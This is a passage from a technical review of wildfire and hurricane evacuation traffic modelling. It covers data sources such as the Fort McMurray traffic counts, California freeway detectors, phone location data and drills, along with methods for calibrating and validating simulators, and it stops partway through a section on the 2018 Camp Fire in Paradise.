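| Reconstructions from radio logs, messages and interviews | The order of events, such as road closures and crashes | Approximate times; nothing on events that nobody reported |
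| Drills | Each household's steps, timed by observers | Volunteers, no fire, little traffic |

### Fort McMurray, May 2016

Highway 63 is the only highway in and out of Fort McMurray, a city in the forests of northern Alberta. It runs through the city from north to south, so everyone who drove away from the 2016 fire passed a traffic counter just north or just south of the city. Woo, Hui and colleagues (2017) combined the hourly counts with flight records to reconstruct the evacuation of about 88,000 people in *Reconstructing an Emergency Evacuation by Ground and Air*.

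The Fort McMurray fire covered two hectares when people discovered it on May 1, 2016. Officials evacuated three subdivisions, which held about 5 percent of the population. At 2 p.m. on May 3 they ordered residents to leave the southern neighborhoods closest to the fire, and at 6:20 p.m. they ordered everyone else to leave. They told some residents to drive north to the oil sands work camps and others to drive south.

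Woo and colleagues compared the counts south of the city with the averages for the same weekdays over the previous three months. Traffic was normal until about 2 p.m. on May 3 and then rose steeply. It peaked between 7 and 8 p.m. at about 2,600 vehicles an hour, a third of them driving south in the northbound lanes. Drivers started this contraflow themselves at about 5 p.m., without a government plan, and it lasted until about 1 a.m. North of the city, drivers did the same from 4 to 8 p.m.

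Combining the counts from both sides of the city gives what Woo and colleagues call an evacuation response curve, the cumulative share of vehicles that had left over time. About 45 percent had left by the time of the general order, 80 percent by 9 or 10 p.m., and almost 90 percent by midnight. The curve flattened overnight and rose again in the middle of the next morning, when people who had stayed the night drove out.

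The curve is S-shaped, as in hurricanes, but it is much steeper and has almost no early tail. In hurricanes, 15 to 20 percent of evacuees leave before the mandatory order. The 45 percent at Fort McMurray is not directly comparable, because the southern neighborhoods had been under their own order for more than four hours.

On May 5, smoke and fire closed the highway south of the city and stranded the people who had gone north to the camps. Oil companies flew many of them out from private airstrips. On May 6 and 7, police escorted others south through the burning city in convoys of 50 vehicles. Woo and colleagues estimate that 58,000 people drove south in the first two days, 23,000 flew out and 9,000 left in the convoys. They calculate that without the flights, the police would have needed another 190 convoys.

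The clearance time therefore depends on where the danger area ends. The city emptied in about a day and a half, but the region took five days. A simulator that treats the northern camps as safe destinations would stop measuring at the earlier time, when thousands of people were still cut off.

### What the counters could not record

The counters recorded vehicles, so Woo and colleagues had to assume how many people were in each. They used 2, reasoning that families in danger may have left together, although census and vehicle-ownership figures imply 1.6. With 1.6, their total of 90,000 evacuees falls to under 77,000. The northbound figures also suggest fewer than 2, since officials reported that 17,000 people went north and the counter there recorded 12,000 vehicles, or 1.4 people in each. The estimate of 90,000 is therefore close to the official 88,000 partly because of the assumed occupancy.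 The estimate also includes camp workers, whom the official figure leaves out. Modelers would do better to compare a simulator with the vehicle counts directly.

A more serious problem for modelers is that the response curve shows when vehicles passed the counter, not when they left home. In the invented town with one exit, all 9,000 vehicles set off within three hours, but a counter at the exit would record 1,500 an hour for six hours. When there is a queue, a counter measures how fast the road lets vehicles through.

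The Fort McMurray curve looks like that of a road at capacity. On average, about 10 percent of the vehicles left each hour between 2 p.m. and the general order, and about 11 percent left each hour for the next three hours. Social media posts describe heavy southbound congestion until past midnight. Many residents probably set off well before they reached the counters, but the delay can't be calculated from the counts.

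If a modeler used this curve as the simulator's departure curve, vehicles would enter the simulated highway at the rate they left the real one. Hardly any queue would form, but the clearance time would still be about right. That match would not be evidence that the traffic model is accurate, because the input curve already largely determines the clearance time.

The hourly totals also contain no speeds or queue lengths, and the two counters next to the city did not measure traffic on its streets. A simulator could therefore put the worst jam in the wrong neighborhood and still match every count.

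The counts also don't show how much contraflow helped. About 870 vehicles used the reversed lanes in the busiest hour, but some of them would otherwise have left later in the ordinary lanes. Woo and colleagues judge that contraflow added capacity when the city needed it, which is likely. They also judge that a planned version would have added more capacity and been safer, and they suspect that the improvised one blocked emergency vehicles.

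Highway 881, a two-lane road that branches off Highway 63 south of the city, has been called underused in the first 12 hours. Traffic there peaked at almost 300 vehicles an hour, compared with about 100 on a normal day. But the counter was about 250 kilometers from Fort McMurray and did not count anyone who stopped before reaching it. If the bottleneck was on Highway 63 before the fork, sending more drivers down Highway 881 would not have emptied the city any faster.

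The records can still support a demanding test if the departure times come from another source. The simulator would have to reproduce the hourly flow in both directions. Woo and colleagues did not run a simulation, and they left fitting standard departure curves to later work.

The partial evacuation of Fort McMurray in May 2024 could provide a second test. A modeler could fit a simulator to the 2016 counts, keep its parameters fixed, and predict the 2024 traffic. The highway and many of the residents would be the same, but the number of vehicles would differ. A failed prediction could result from errors in the model or from changes since 2016. The province was still widening Highway 63 in 2016, and people who have fled one fire may leave sooner the next time.

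### Speed and capacity on California's freeways

Many of California's freeway detectors measure speed as well as flow. The state's Performance Measurement System collects data from more than 19,000 detector stations, most of which use loops of wire set into the road. A vehicle passing over a loop lowers the loop's inductance by a few percent. A second loop three or four meters farther on makes it possible to measure the vehicle's speed.

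*The analysis of traffic data of wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Janfeshanaraghi and colleagues, 2023) cites tests in Minnesota in which similar loops counted vehicles with 97 to 99.9 percent accuracy. Counts may be less accurate during evacuations, because loops can miss vehicles in stop-and-go traffic (Rafi and Hasan, 2026, *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction*).

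Heavier traffic lowers average speeds during an evacuation, so researchers fit a speed-density relation to the evacuation data and another to routine data, then compare speeds at equal density. *Traffic dynamics during the 2019 Kincade wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the October 2019 fire in Sonoma County, using 69,116 data points from 24 locations. Vehicles were about 3.5 kilometers an hour slower than on routine days in both light and heavy traffic, and road capacity was about 5 percent lower.

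The Glass Fire reached the same county a year later, and the second Rohaert study used the same freeway, US 101. Of the county's 301 detector stations, 25 met the study's requirements to measure speed directly, deliver at least 97 percent reliable data and stand at least two kilometers apart. Visual inspection removed another 15, including seven that the database listed as being on main lanes but that were on ramps or in merging zones.

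Rohaert and colleagues then compared Monday to Wednesday of the evacuation week with the same days in three ordinary weeks. They found speeds 1.07 to 1.23 kilometers an hour lower, depending on the statistical method, and capacity 1.9 to 3.1 percent lower. The paper's discussion gives somewhat larger figures, up to 1.72 kilometers an hour and 4.7 percent. Janfeshanaraghi, Rohaert and colleagues found a much larger effect for the 2020 Silverado Fire in Southern California.

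| Fire | Speed, compared with routine days | Capacity, compared with routine days |
|---|---|---|
| Kincade, 2019 | 3.5 km/h lower | About 5 percent lower |
| Glass, 2020 | 1.1 to 1.7 km/h lower | 2 to 5 percent lower |
| Silverado, 2020 | 7.5 km/h lower | 14 percent lower (Interstate 5) |

An earlier study of hurricane evacuations found capacity losses of 10 to 16 percent. Possible reasons include heavier loads, longer vehicles and drivers leaving larger gaps because they feel at risk.

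The Glass figure is probably low because the freeway carried few evacuees. The stations counted about 22,300 vehicles a day during the evacuation and between 22,100 and 22,700 in the routine weeks. The evacuation zones lay on one side of the freeway, but in the Kincade Fire they lay on both. Vehicle lengths also suggest that few evacuees used the freeway. They changed significantly during the Kincade evacuation, as one would expect if people took trailers and campers, but hardly at all during the Glass Fire.

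In the invented town, a 5 percent loss of capacity adds 19 minutes to the six-hour clearance time, and a 14 percent loss adds almost an hour. But these losses were all measured on freeways. People are often trapped on small roads close to the fire, where the state has no detectors and smoke may slow drivers much more.

The freeway data also contain very little information about jams. In the Glass Fire data, 98.6 percent of the points have a density below 20 vehicles per kilometer of lane, which is fairly free-flowing traffic. Rohaert and colleagues gave the rare congested points extra weight, but the fit still relied on little data at high densities. In one of their three models, the jam density rises from 192 vehicles per kilometer on routine days to 231 during the evacuation. That would leave 4.3 meters for each stationary car, less than the length of many cars.

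At that spacing, the queue in the invented town would fill 12 miles of one lane instead of 22. Detector data like these can support a simulator's free speed and, roughly, its capacity, but its queue lengths need other evidence.

Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues (2023), in *WUI-NITY 3*, released the Glass and Silverado data so that any modeler could use them.

### Who left, and when: the Palisades and Eaton fires

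On January 7, 2025, the Palisades Fire started at about 10:30 a.m. on the western edge of Los Angeles, and the Eaton Fire started at 6:18 p.m. near Altadena and Pasadena. Official records list 12 civilian deaths from the Palisades Fire and 19 from the Eaton Fire.

The region has many freeway detectors, but evacuees are hard to find in their data. Rafi and Hasan trained a forecasting model on ordinary traffic from October to December 2024 and tested it on the first 37 hours of the fires. Using only the detectors' recent readings and no information about the fires, the model still predicted hourly flow at 1,820 stations, up to six hours ahead, with an average error of about 6 percent of the mean flow.

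The model could partly adapt to the evacuation because its input included the previous six hours of traffic, but most of its success more likely came from the regular daily traffic that dominates a huge city's freeways. The forecasts were worst on Interstate 210, the freeway closest to the Eaton Fire, where the percentage error was more than twice that on Interstate 405. An evacuation simulator could likewise match the region's freeway counts closely and still be badly wrong about the few thousand cars trying to leave the hills.

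Location data from phones can show which neighborhoods emptied. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* uses counts of Facebook users with location services on, grouped into 2.4-kilometer squares and eight-hour periods. To protect privacy, Facebook withholds counts below ten, adds random noise, and blends each square's count with those of neighboring squares.

At the peak, the population was about 60 percent below its usual level in the Palisades evacuation zones and about 40 percent below in the Eaton zones. The drop ranged from 0 to 95 percent across grid squares and tended to be larger close to the fire. The usual level is an average over 45 days before the event. If those days ran right up to the fires, they included Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, when many people are away from home.

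The clearest result is from Altadena, where residents east of Lake Avenue received an evacuation order at about 8 p.m. on January 7, while the first order for the west side came at 3:25 a.m. People in the east began to leave soon after their order. In the west, the population fell substantially only after the 3:25 order, and the share who had left peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. The study lists 17 deaths in the Eaton Fire, all west of Lake Avenue and 15 of them in the area that got its first order at 3:25.

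This is good evidence that the timing of orders matters, but the two sides also differed in how close the fire was and when it arrived. Some people in the west left before any order, probably because they saw the fire. Eight-hour periods are also too coarse to measure how long people took to respond. Departures at 12:30 a.m. and 7:30 a.m. fall into the same period, and the whole invented town could empty within one period.

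The study's cumulative departure curves have a flaw that a modeler should correct before using them. They add up the number of users missing from a square in each eight-hour period, so someone who leaves in the first period and stays away for three days is counted nine times. If all 100 users in a square did this, the curve would show 11 percent departed after the first period and 33 percent after 24 hours, when the correct figure is 100 percent both times.

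The study reports that cumulative evacuation reached about 40 percent within 24 hours in both fires, and Rafi and Hasan repeat this as the share of evacuations that took place on the first day. But because of how the curve is defined, it could be at 40 percent even if nearly all evacuees had left by then. A simulator fitted to the curve would have people leaving far too slowly. Using the change in the missing population from one period to the next would avoid the repeated counting, although it would still miss people who leave while others return.

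GPS traces from individual phones are more detailed. For the Kincade Fire, researchers have published more than 21,000 highway routes recovered from such traces. But they have to use an algorithm to identify which phones belong to residents and which trips are evacuations, and its errors may be systematic. The data are also expensive, and coverage is sparse in the rural places where many fires burn.

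### Surveys and reconstructions

Only surveys record why people left when they did. They can also reach households that no detector or phone record identifies, such as those who stayed. Their main weaknesses are faulty memory and small samples. Zhao and Wong built their Berkeley simulation partly on three online surveys of evacuees from California fires, with 37, 175 and 254 respondents. Even if the respondents were a random sample of evacuees, which is unlikely for an online survey, a result of 50 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 37 respondents and about 6 points with 254. Surveys also can't include anyone who died.

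Reconstructions of an evacuation identify the events needed to interpret its traffic counts. At Fort McMurray, the counters registered direction by lane, so they recorded every car that fled south in a northbound lane as driving into the city. Woo and colleagues could correct this only because photographs on Twitter and messages from the province's transport department showed when contraflow began and ended. Radio logs and interviews can establish the timing of road closures, crashes and burnovers, as in NIST's reconstruction of the 2018 Camp Fire.

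Errors in reconstructions based on people's memories and tweets are harder to quantify. People remember the order of events better than the time, and there are few records of streets where nothing dramatic happened. A tweet reporting "heavy congestion" doesn't give traffic speed. A modeler can use a reconstruction to check whether a road jammed during a certain hour, but rarely how many cars were on it.

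### The Roxborough Park drill

A drill lets researchers place observers before anyone leaves. *Roxborough Park Community Wildfire Evacuation Drill* (Gwynne, Ronchi and colleagues, 2023) records one held on a Saturday morning in 2019 in Roxborough Park, a community of about 900 homes near Denver, Colorado, with forest on three sides. At 9 a.m. the participants received an alert by text, email or phone, then drove out through one of three gates to a fire station. The drill had 133 registered households, and an estimated five to ten more joined on the day.

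Observers at the gates timed vehicles at an average of 23 minutes after the alert, with a range of 2 to 105 minutes. In a survey, participants reported an average delay of 15 minutes. Part of the difference is the drive from home to the gate. For a later drill in the same community, researchers put that drive at between half a minute and four minutes, which would explain at most half of the gap. The rest may come from faulty memory or from who answered, since the observers had 107 data points and the survey only 69.

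Gwynne and colleagues then simulated the drill in WUI-NITY and in EMS, a program that models each car individually and draws its inputs at random. They ran nine scenarios in each program, combining three versions of the delays with three assumptions about routes.

The choice of delay data affected the results far more than the choice of routes, and the two programs did best with different delay data. With pooled delays timed at the gates and the routes that people took in the drill, WUI-NITY came within 1 percent of the time by which 99 percent of the households had arrived, while EMS overshot it by 18 percent. With the self-reported delays, EMS came within 1 percent in one scenario, while WUI-NITY fell short by as much as 20 percent. This is because EMS simulates the walk to the car, the boarding and the drive to the gate, so it counts these steps twice when the delays are timed at the gate.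 WUI-NITY doesn't simulate them separately, so its delays have to include them.

Gwynne and colleagues find the results encouraging because each program came within 5 percent when its input suited its design. This is a useful guide to setting up a model, but weak evidence that either program can predict an evacuation. They ran the simulations after seeing the data, to limit the influence of the user's choices. The best of nine scenarios is also bound to look better than a single prediction made in advance. Most importantly, the programs received the measured delays as input. The delay at the gates averaged 23 minutes and the whole evacuation 31, so the input already included about three-quarters of the average evacuation time.

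The drill did not test the traffic models. Gwynne and colleagues note that the roads never reached capacity. The 143 vehicles were spread over more than an hour and a half, and a single road that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour could pass them all in six minutes. WUI-NITY's largest error was 27 to 40 percent in the time of the last arrival, and it came mostly from one household that arrived 48 minutes after everyone else.

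The delays are useful, but they come from participants who knew when the alert would come, and several left before it. The community repeated the exercise in June 2024, and this time residents knew the date but not the hour. Dugstad, Bénichou and colleagues (2026) report in *Drilling for disaster preparedness* that it took more than 28 minutes for 90 percent to set off and more than 48 minutes for 90 percent to arrive. The 128 households registered 177 vehicles, or 1.4 per household, whereas the simulations of the 2019 drill had assumed one. The participants were 66 years old on average, and emergency officers knocked on their doors.

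Such delays are best taken as a measurement of how long prepared households need when they are at home and not frightened. Many households would probably take longer in a real fire, because parents have to collect children on a weekday and people are asleep at 3:25 in the morning. Others may leave faster than they would in a drill, since someone who sees flames at the end of the street may go without packing.

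Drills can also show how much each method of collecting traffic data errs, because several methods can record the same cars. *Traffic Flow Data Collection Methods During Wildfire Evacuation* (Dugstad, Berthiaume et al., 2026) compared drones, human observers, automatic counters, questionnaires and postcards at the 2024 drill. Drones captured the overall flow well but took a lot of work before and after. Observers gave detail but were prone to errors in busy places. The automatic counters ran continuously but couldn't separate participants from other traffic, a weakness they share with the freeway data from Los Angeles.

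Slides published by NIST list the 2019 drill and the Kincade Fire traffic data as the validation tests for WUI-NITY. The drill measured delays without congestion, and the Kincade traffic detectors did not record departure times. A simulator could match both datasets and still be wrong about how long a jam lasts when a whole town is ordered to evacuate at once.

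## Calibration: fitting a model to a recorded evacuation

The result of fitting a simulator to a past evacuation depends on which parameters the modeler adjusts, how they measure disagreement between the simulation and the records, and which records they hold out for testing.

### Parameters, misfit and search

An evacuation model usually has four groups of adjustable parameters: the departure curve, the number of vehicles each household takes, road capacities, and the way drivers choose routes. The departure curve's parameters depend on the shape assumed for it. *Gulf Coast Megaregion Evacuation Traffic Simulation Modeling and Analysis* (Zhang and Wolshon, 2015) lists Weibull, uniform, sigmoid and Poisson curves among those that earlier studies assumed. A uniform curve, in which the same number of vehicles leave each hour, has one parameter, its duration. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, has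 two, its midpoint and its steepness. Extra parameters make it easier to match a recorded evacuation, so a close match becomes weaker evidence that the model is right.

A common measure of misfit is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( Σ(m − c)² / n )

Here m is the modeled flow for one hour at one detector, c is the counted flow for the same hour, and the sum runs over all n pairs. The result is in vehicles per hour, so it is easy to read, but an error of 200 vehicles counts the same on a side street as on a freeway.

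Traffic engineers therefore often use the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers, a London transport planner who devised it in the 1970s:

GEH = √( 2(m − c)² / (m + c) )

If a model gives 1,700 vehicles an hour and the detector counted 1,500, the GEH is √(80,000 / 3,200), or 5, the usual limit for an acceptable match. The same overestimate of 200 vehicles gives a GEH of 14 on a road that carried 100 vehicles an hour and 2.6 on one that carried 6,000. The formula works only for hourly flows. If the first road's flows are added up over six hours, the totals are 10,200 and 9,000 vehicles, and the GEH rises to 12.

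The invented town with one exit shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose its exit really passes 1,500 vehicles an hour, but the modeler has set the capacity to 1,700. The model then clears the town 42 minutes too early, yet it matches the six-hour total of 9,000 vehicles exactly. Its hourly GEH is a borderline 5 for the first five hours and a very poor 32 for the sixth, when 500 vehicles leave the simulated town and 1,500 leave the real one. The RMSE is 447 vehicles an hour, and most of it comes from the sixth hour.

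A misfit measure can also give too much influence to the most common conditions in the data. Rohaert and colleagues corrected for this in the Glass Fire data by weighting each reading by half the gap in density between its two neighbors, so a lone reading from a jam counted for more than one of thousands from free-flowing traffic.

The modeler then searches for the parameter values that give the smallest misfit, and computing time limits how thorough the search can be. Bian (2025), in *Testing the Hurricane Evacuation Modeling Package (HEMP)*, needed about 110 minutes to simulate three days of traffic out of New Orleans and tried 20 settings for route choice. Feng and Lin, in *Modeling and Analyzing the Traffic Flow during Evacuation in Hurricane Irma (2017)*, used a much simpler traffic model that calculates each road's travel time from its flow and simulates five days of evacuation across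 all of Florida in about ten seconds.

Even at that speed, testing every combination of five values for each of Feng and Lin's ten behavioral parameters would take nearly 10 million runs, or about three years on one processor. They instead fitted the model in stages. They had already used highway counts to reconstruct how many people left each area in each three-hour period, and they fitted the departure model to those numbers. Next they fitted the choice of destinations. Finally, they adjusted the only parameter left, a route-choice parameter that governs how strongly drivers prefer the faster road, until the simulated highway flows matched the counts as closely as possible. Fitting in stages makes the search manageable, but an error in the departures carries over into everything fitted afterward.

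Feng and Lin estimated the uncertainty in the route-choice parameter by refitting it on samples of 90 percent of the observations. The estimates stayed between 0.019 and 0.023 per minute. This narrow range shows that the counts determine the parameter well if the rest of the model is correct, but a different model might also fit the same counts.

The last step is to test the fitted model on data that were not used to fit it, but modelers often have none. In a review of calibration methods, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that without independent data, calibration and validation become a single task. Feng and Lin's test comes close to this, because they fitted the parameters to traffic from Irma itself. At three highway sites, their fitted model had RMSEs of 146, 43 and 85 vehicles an hour, compared with 194, 61 and 173 when it used departure parameters from an earlier survey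 in Louisiana. This is good evidence that the Louisiana parameters did not suit Irma, but the fitted model's errors would probably be larger in the next storm.

### One exit count, three departure curves

Suppose a detector at the invented town's exit records 1,500 vehicles an hour for six hours. The modeler knows that 9,000 vehicles left and wants to find when they set off. The exit would pass 1,500 an hour for six hours whether they all left home within one hour, two or three. All three models match the detector exactly, with an RMSE and a GEH of zero.

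The models produce different queues, although in all of them the average vehicle passes the exit three hours after the evacuation order. If departures are spread evenly over D hours, the average vehicle leaves D/2 hours after the order, so the mean delay is 3 − D/2 hours.

| Vehicles set off over | Exit count | Longest queue | Mean delay | Latest departure that gets out by hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
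| 1 hour | 1,500 an hour for 6 hours | 7,500 vehicles | 2.5 hours | 40 minutes after the order |
| 2 hours | 1,500 an hour for 6 hours | 6,000 vehicles | 2.0 hours | 80 minutes |
| 3 hours | 1,500 an hour for 6 hours | 4,500 vehicles | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |

The mean delay is also the most that staging departures could save. If officials could time every departure so that each vehicle reached the exit just as there was room for it, nobody would queue, and people would spend that time at home instead of in their cars. This maximum saving is 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 hours per vehicle in the three models, and the exit count cannot be used to choose between them.

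The models disagree more dangerously under a more realistic plan, in which officials order out three zones of 3,000 vehicles each, two hours apart. Each zone takes as long to leave after its order as the whole town did before. In the one-hour and two-hour models, the town still clears in six hours. In the three-hour model, only 1,000 vehicles an hour set off at first, so the exit runs below capacity and the last vehicle gets out an hour later. If the fire closes the exit after four hours, 6,000 vehicles have escaped in the first two models but only 5,000 in the third. Under a general order, 6,000 escape in all three. An algorithm trained in the one-hour model could therefore learn to stagger the orders, because doing so cuts delay without lengthening the evacuation. If the town actually leaves over three hours and the exit closes after four, that policy traps 1,000 more vehicles than a general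 order would.

Holding back part of the exit data doesn't help distinguish the three models, because all three, when fitted to the first three hours of counts, predict the last three hours perfectly. A more accurate detector at the exit wouldn't help either, because the six hourly counts depend only on the road's capacity and the total number of vehicles.

To tell the three models apart, the modeler needs an observation from upstream of the exit. One hour after the order, the queue is 7,500 vehicles long in the first model, 3,000 in the second and 1,500 in the third, so one drone photograph of the whole queue would be enough. One car's travel time would also be enough. If a car passes the exit four hours after the order, it left home 40 minutes, 80 minutes or two hours after the order, depending on the model. A phone trace would show the departure time, and a driver's memory might be accurate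 enough. A counter on the residential streets would also work if it were upstream of the queue.

The number of vehicles per household raises the same problem. In a town of 6,000 households, a count of 9,000 vehicles could mean that every household left, with an average of 1.5 vehicles each, or that 5,000 households left with an average of 1.8 and 1,000 stayed in the path of the fire. A limit of one vehicle per household, which Zhao and Wong tested for Berkeley, would put 6,000 vehicles on the road in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Clearance would take 4 hours in the first case and 3 hours 20 minutes in the second. Road detectors can't count the households that stayed, so the two cases can be distinguished only with a survey or phone data.

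### Twenty fits to Hurricane Ida

Calibrating to real counts can leave just as much undecided. Bian compared simulated and counted traffic at four detectors on routes out of the New Orleans area during the 72 hours before Hurricane Ida's landfall in August 2021. The simulations used 20 combinations of settings. Drivers minimized either travel time or a broader cost that favored interstate highways, their perceptions of the routes were either identical or randomly varied, and the share with live traffic information was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent.

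On US Highway 90 westbound, 15 of the 20 settings had mean squared errors within 0.3 percent of each other. As long as drivers minimized travel time, the fit was practically the same whether 10 or 90 percent of them had live information, so data from the detector there can't be used to estimate that percentage.

Bian judged that the best setting overall had drivers who minimized travel time, varied in their judgment and had live information in half of all cases. This setting fit best at both Interstate 10 detectors but ranked 13th of 20 on Interstate 55 and 12th on US 90. When Bian compared six-hour totals instead of hourly flows, a different setting came first on each of the last two roads. On Interstate 55, the new best setting reversed two of the three choices, with drivers who minimized the broader cost and all judged the routes alike.

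The best fits were also poor. The square root of the lowest error at each detector ranges from about a third of the average flow on US 90 to more than 60 percent on Interstate 55. With errors this large, which setting fits best may depend on some other fault in the model. The simulation left out evacuees from outside four parishes (Louisiana's counties), and Bian suggests this is why it put too little traffic on Interstate 55 and on Interstate 10 westbound the day before landfall. A search over route choice can partly hide such a gap by sending simulated drivers to whichever road is short of traffic. The chosen setting then compensates for the missing evacuees and has little to do with how drivers choose routes.

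This matters when agencies use a fitted model to assess new measures. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes how a New Orleans model, calibrated to traffic counts from Hurricane Katrina, was used to evaluate a proposed service that would tell evacuees about traffic, fuel and lodging, as if it had existed in 2005. The service's benefit depends on how many drivers use such information and how they respond, which are the parameters that the Ida counts constrained only weakly.

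### From routine traffic to an evacuation

Most towns have never recorded an evacuation, but many have records of ordinary traffic. Rohaert and colleagues note that modelers have calibrated wildfire traffic models with data from non-evacuation conditions. How well the resulting parameters apply to an evacuation depends on what they describe.

Parameters that describe cars on an open road seem to carry over well from routine traffic to evacuations. In the Glass Fire data, the free speed was within 1 percent of its routine value in all three fitted speed-density models. Modelers can also use routine traffic to check lane counts, signal timings and junction layouts. Capacity carries over less reliably, since the losses measured on freeways ranged from 2 to 14 percent. A modeler who has only routine data could run the simulator at routine capacity and again at 15 percent below it.

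Ordinary traffic has no equivalent of the departure curve, and asking people in advance when they would leave is an imperfect substitute for a recorded evacuation. In the Louisiana survey that Feng and Lin compared with Irma, people's answers implied that they were more likely to leave between midnight and 6 a.m. than in the evening, but in the model fitted to Irma's traffic, people avoided those hours. Feng and Lin suggest that respondents thought of the empty roads and gave too little weight to darkness and fatigue.

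The most direct evidence on transfer comes from a forecasting model that Rafi and Hasan trained on ordinary traffic and tested on the Palisades and Eaton fires, without retraining it on any data from the fires. The model represents the region's detector stations as a network with 1,778 links that follow the direction of traffic. For each hour, a graph transformer combines each station's readings with those of the station upstream. A long short-term memory network, which is designed for sequences, then uses six hours of these combined readings to forecast the next six. The model has about 280,000 trainable parameters. Rafi and Hasan trained it on 1,977 overlapping sequences of routine traffic and used another 220, from the end of the same period, to choose its settings.

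| Hours ahead | RMSE, all stations (vehicles an hour) | Percentage error, all stations | Percentage error, Interstate 405 | Percentage error, Interstate 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 473 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 6 | 595 | 12.4 | 8.9 | 25.4 |

These errors are small for the region as a whole, where the average flow at a station was about 3,650 vehicles an hour. On Interstate 210, where the average flow was 2,725 vehicles an hour, forecasts six hours ahead were off by 545 on average. That error corresponds to a GEH of about 10, compared with under 5 for forecasts one hour ahead.

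It is hard to tell how much of this error the evacuation caused. Rafi and Hasan point out that Interstate 210 carries less traffic than the other two freeways they examined, which raises its percentage error. They also don't report the model's errors on ordinary days or compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as repeating the previous week's count.

Rafi and Hasan also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the component that learns the lasting characteristics of each station, the overall RMSE rose from 435 to 593. Without the component that passes information between stations, it rose only to 461. The model therefore relied less on traffic moving between stations than on what each station usually records, which is of little help on a road that carries almost only evacuees.

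This model receives new counts every hour. A simulator calibrated to routine traffic and used for evacuation planning also has a harder task, because it must run from the evacuation order to the last car without correction. An error in the first hour's departures affects the queue for the rest of the run.

### What wildfire modelers can borrow from hurricanes

Hurricane researchers began calibrating models to evacuation traffic earlier than wildfire researchers, because large storms send hundreds of thousands of vehicles past highway detectors. *Traffic modelling and simulation for regional multimodal evacuation analysis* describes a model of New Orleans with more than a million vehicles over two days, and presents it as the first to use field-recorded evacuation data for calibration and validation. *Modeling Regional Hurricane Evacuation Events* (2015), by Montz and Zhang, later set out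 a general framework and applied it to southeastern Louisiana, including New Orleans and Baton Rouge.

The framework treats calibration and validation as separate procedures. In the Louisiana case, Montz and Zhang first adjusted the traffic assignment, the part of the model that distributes trips over routes, until its flows matched the traffic counts as closely as possible. They then checked flows across the network and found that the model needed background traffic, meaning trips by people who were not evacuating.

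Wildfire modelers can adopt this directly. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 vehicles an hour at the invented town's exit were through traffic, so only 7,200 of the 9,000 counted vehicles came from the town. Police could turn the through traffic away at a roadblock and cut the clearance time from 6 hours to 4 hours 48 minutes. A model without background traffic counts all 9,000 vehicles as evacuees, so it overstates how many residents got out and can't show the effect of the roadblock.

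Choosing the right amount of background traffic is harder. Bian added the counts from the same days of the previous week. These counts closely matched Ida's traffic for the first 30 hours of the simulation, when few people were evacuating. They may have been less suitable later, because people cancel ordinary trips as a storm approaches and make extra trips for supplies. In a wildfire, there is even less time to see which trips have stopped.

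Dixit, Montz and Wolshon (2011), in *Validation techniques for region-level microscopic mass evacuation traffic simulations*, concluded that regression was the most appropriate statistical method for comparing simulated traffic with the counts from Hurricane Katrina. A modeler plots simulated flows against observed ones and fits a line. If the model is accurate, the points lie close to a line through zero with a slope of 1. The slope matters as much as the scatter, since a model that halved every count would still put all the points exactly on a line. Dixit and colleagues also found color maps of speed and volume over space and time useful for locating bottlenecks. Wildfire modelers could use the same kind of map, with road closure times marked on it.

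The departure models are harder to apply to wildfires. Feng and Lin's model uses the storm's forecast strength, its distance, the risk of a storm surge, the time of day and any evacuation order. The first three have no direct equivalent in a fire that starts a few miles from town. During Irma, few people left at night, but people fleeing a fire may not have time to wait for morning.

Departure-time models transfer imperfectly even between hurricanes. Bian used models estimated from earlier storms to predict what households did before Ida. The models predicted that 52 percent of households would evacuate, close to the 49 percent found by a survey after the storm. But they also predicted that 52 percent of evacuees would leave the day before landfall and 10 percent three days before, compared with 40 and 20 percent in the survey. Bian then changed the parameters that link departures to the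 storm's distance, which brought the departure shares within five percentage points of the survey. Bian derived the new values partly from when people had left before Ida, so this close match is a result of calibration and doesn't show that the model would have predicted Ida's departures in advance. However, Bian expects that live storm forecasts could supply the values in future.

Hurricanes also return to the same places. Southeastern Louisiana has traffic records from Katrina, Gustav and Ida, so a modeler can fit the model to one storm and test it on another. If a town has fled a wildfire only once, the modeler has to hold back a different kind of record from that evacuation, for instance by fitting the model to the exit counts and then testing it against when particular streets jammed.

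## Validation against the Paradise evacuation of 2018

The Camp Fire burned down most of Paradise, California, on November 8, 2018. It killed 85 people and forced about 40,000 out of Paradise and the neighboring communities of Magalia and Concow. A detailed record of when the streets of Paradise jammed makes it possible to test simulators against the evacuation, although nobody counted the vehicles that left the town. Several groups have since simulated the evacuation.

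Maranghides, Link and colleagues (2023) compiled the record for NIST in *A Case Study of the Camp Fire*. They interviewed 157 people, mainly first responders, and combined their accounts with radio logs, 911 recordings, photographs, videos and the position logs of fire engines. This produced more than 2,600 observations, each with a place and a time, and over 1,100 of them describe traffic. They did not survey residents, so the record doesn't show when people left home or where they were trying to go.

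### Orders and fire arrival

The fire started at about 6:20 a.m., 7.5 miles from Paradise. Wind carried embers far ahead of it, and the first report of fire inside the town came at 7:49. The main front reached the eastern edge at about 8:30, and by then at least 30 spot fires had started in the town.

Paradise's evacuation plan divided the town into 14 zones and assumed that only a few would have to leave at the same time. The incident commander, the fire officer in charge, followed this plan at first, requesting evacuation orders at 7:46 for the easternmost zones. At 8:03 the county's emergency command center told the police that it had ordered the whole town to leave. The commander didn't know this, and at 8:49 was still requesting orders for zones that had already been ordered to leave.

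| Zones | Evacuation order (a.m.) | First fire seen in the zone (a.m.) | Time from order to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 7:46 | 7:50 and 7:49 | 3 to 4 minutes |
| 14 | 7:46 | 8:47 | 61 minutes |
| 7 | 8:01 | 8:00 | Fire came first |
| 2 | 8:01 | 8:15 | 14 minutes |
| 13 | 8:01 | 9:00 | 59 minutes |
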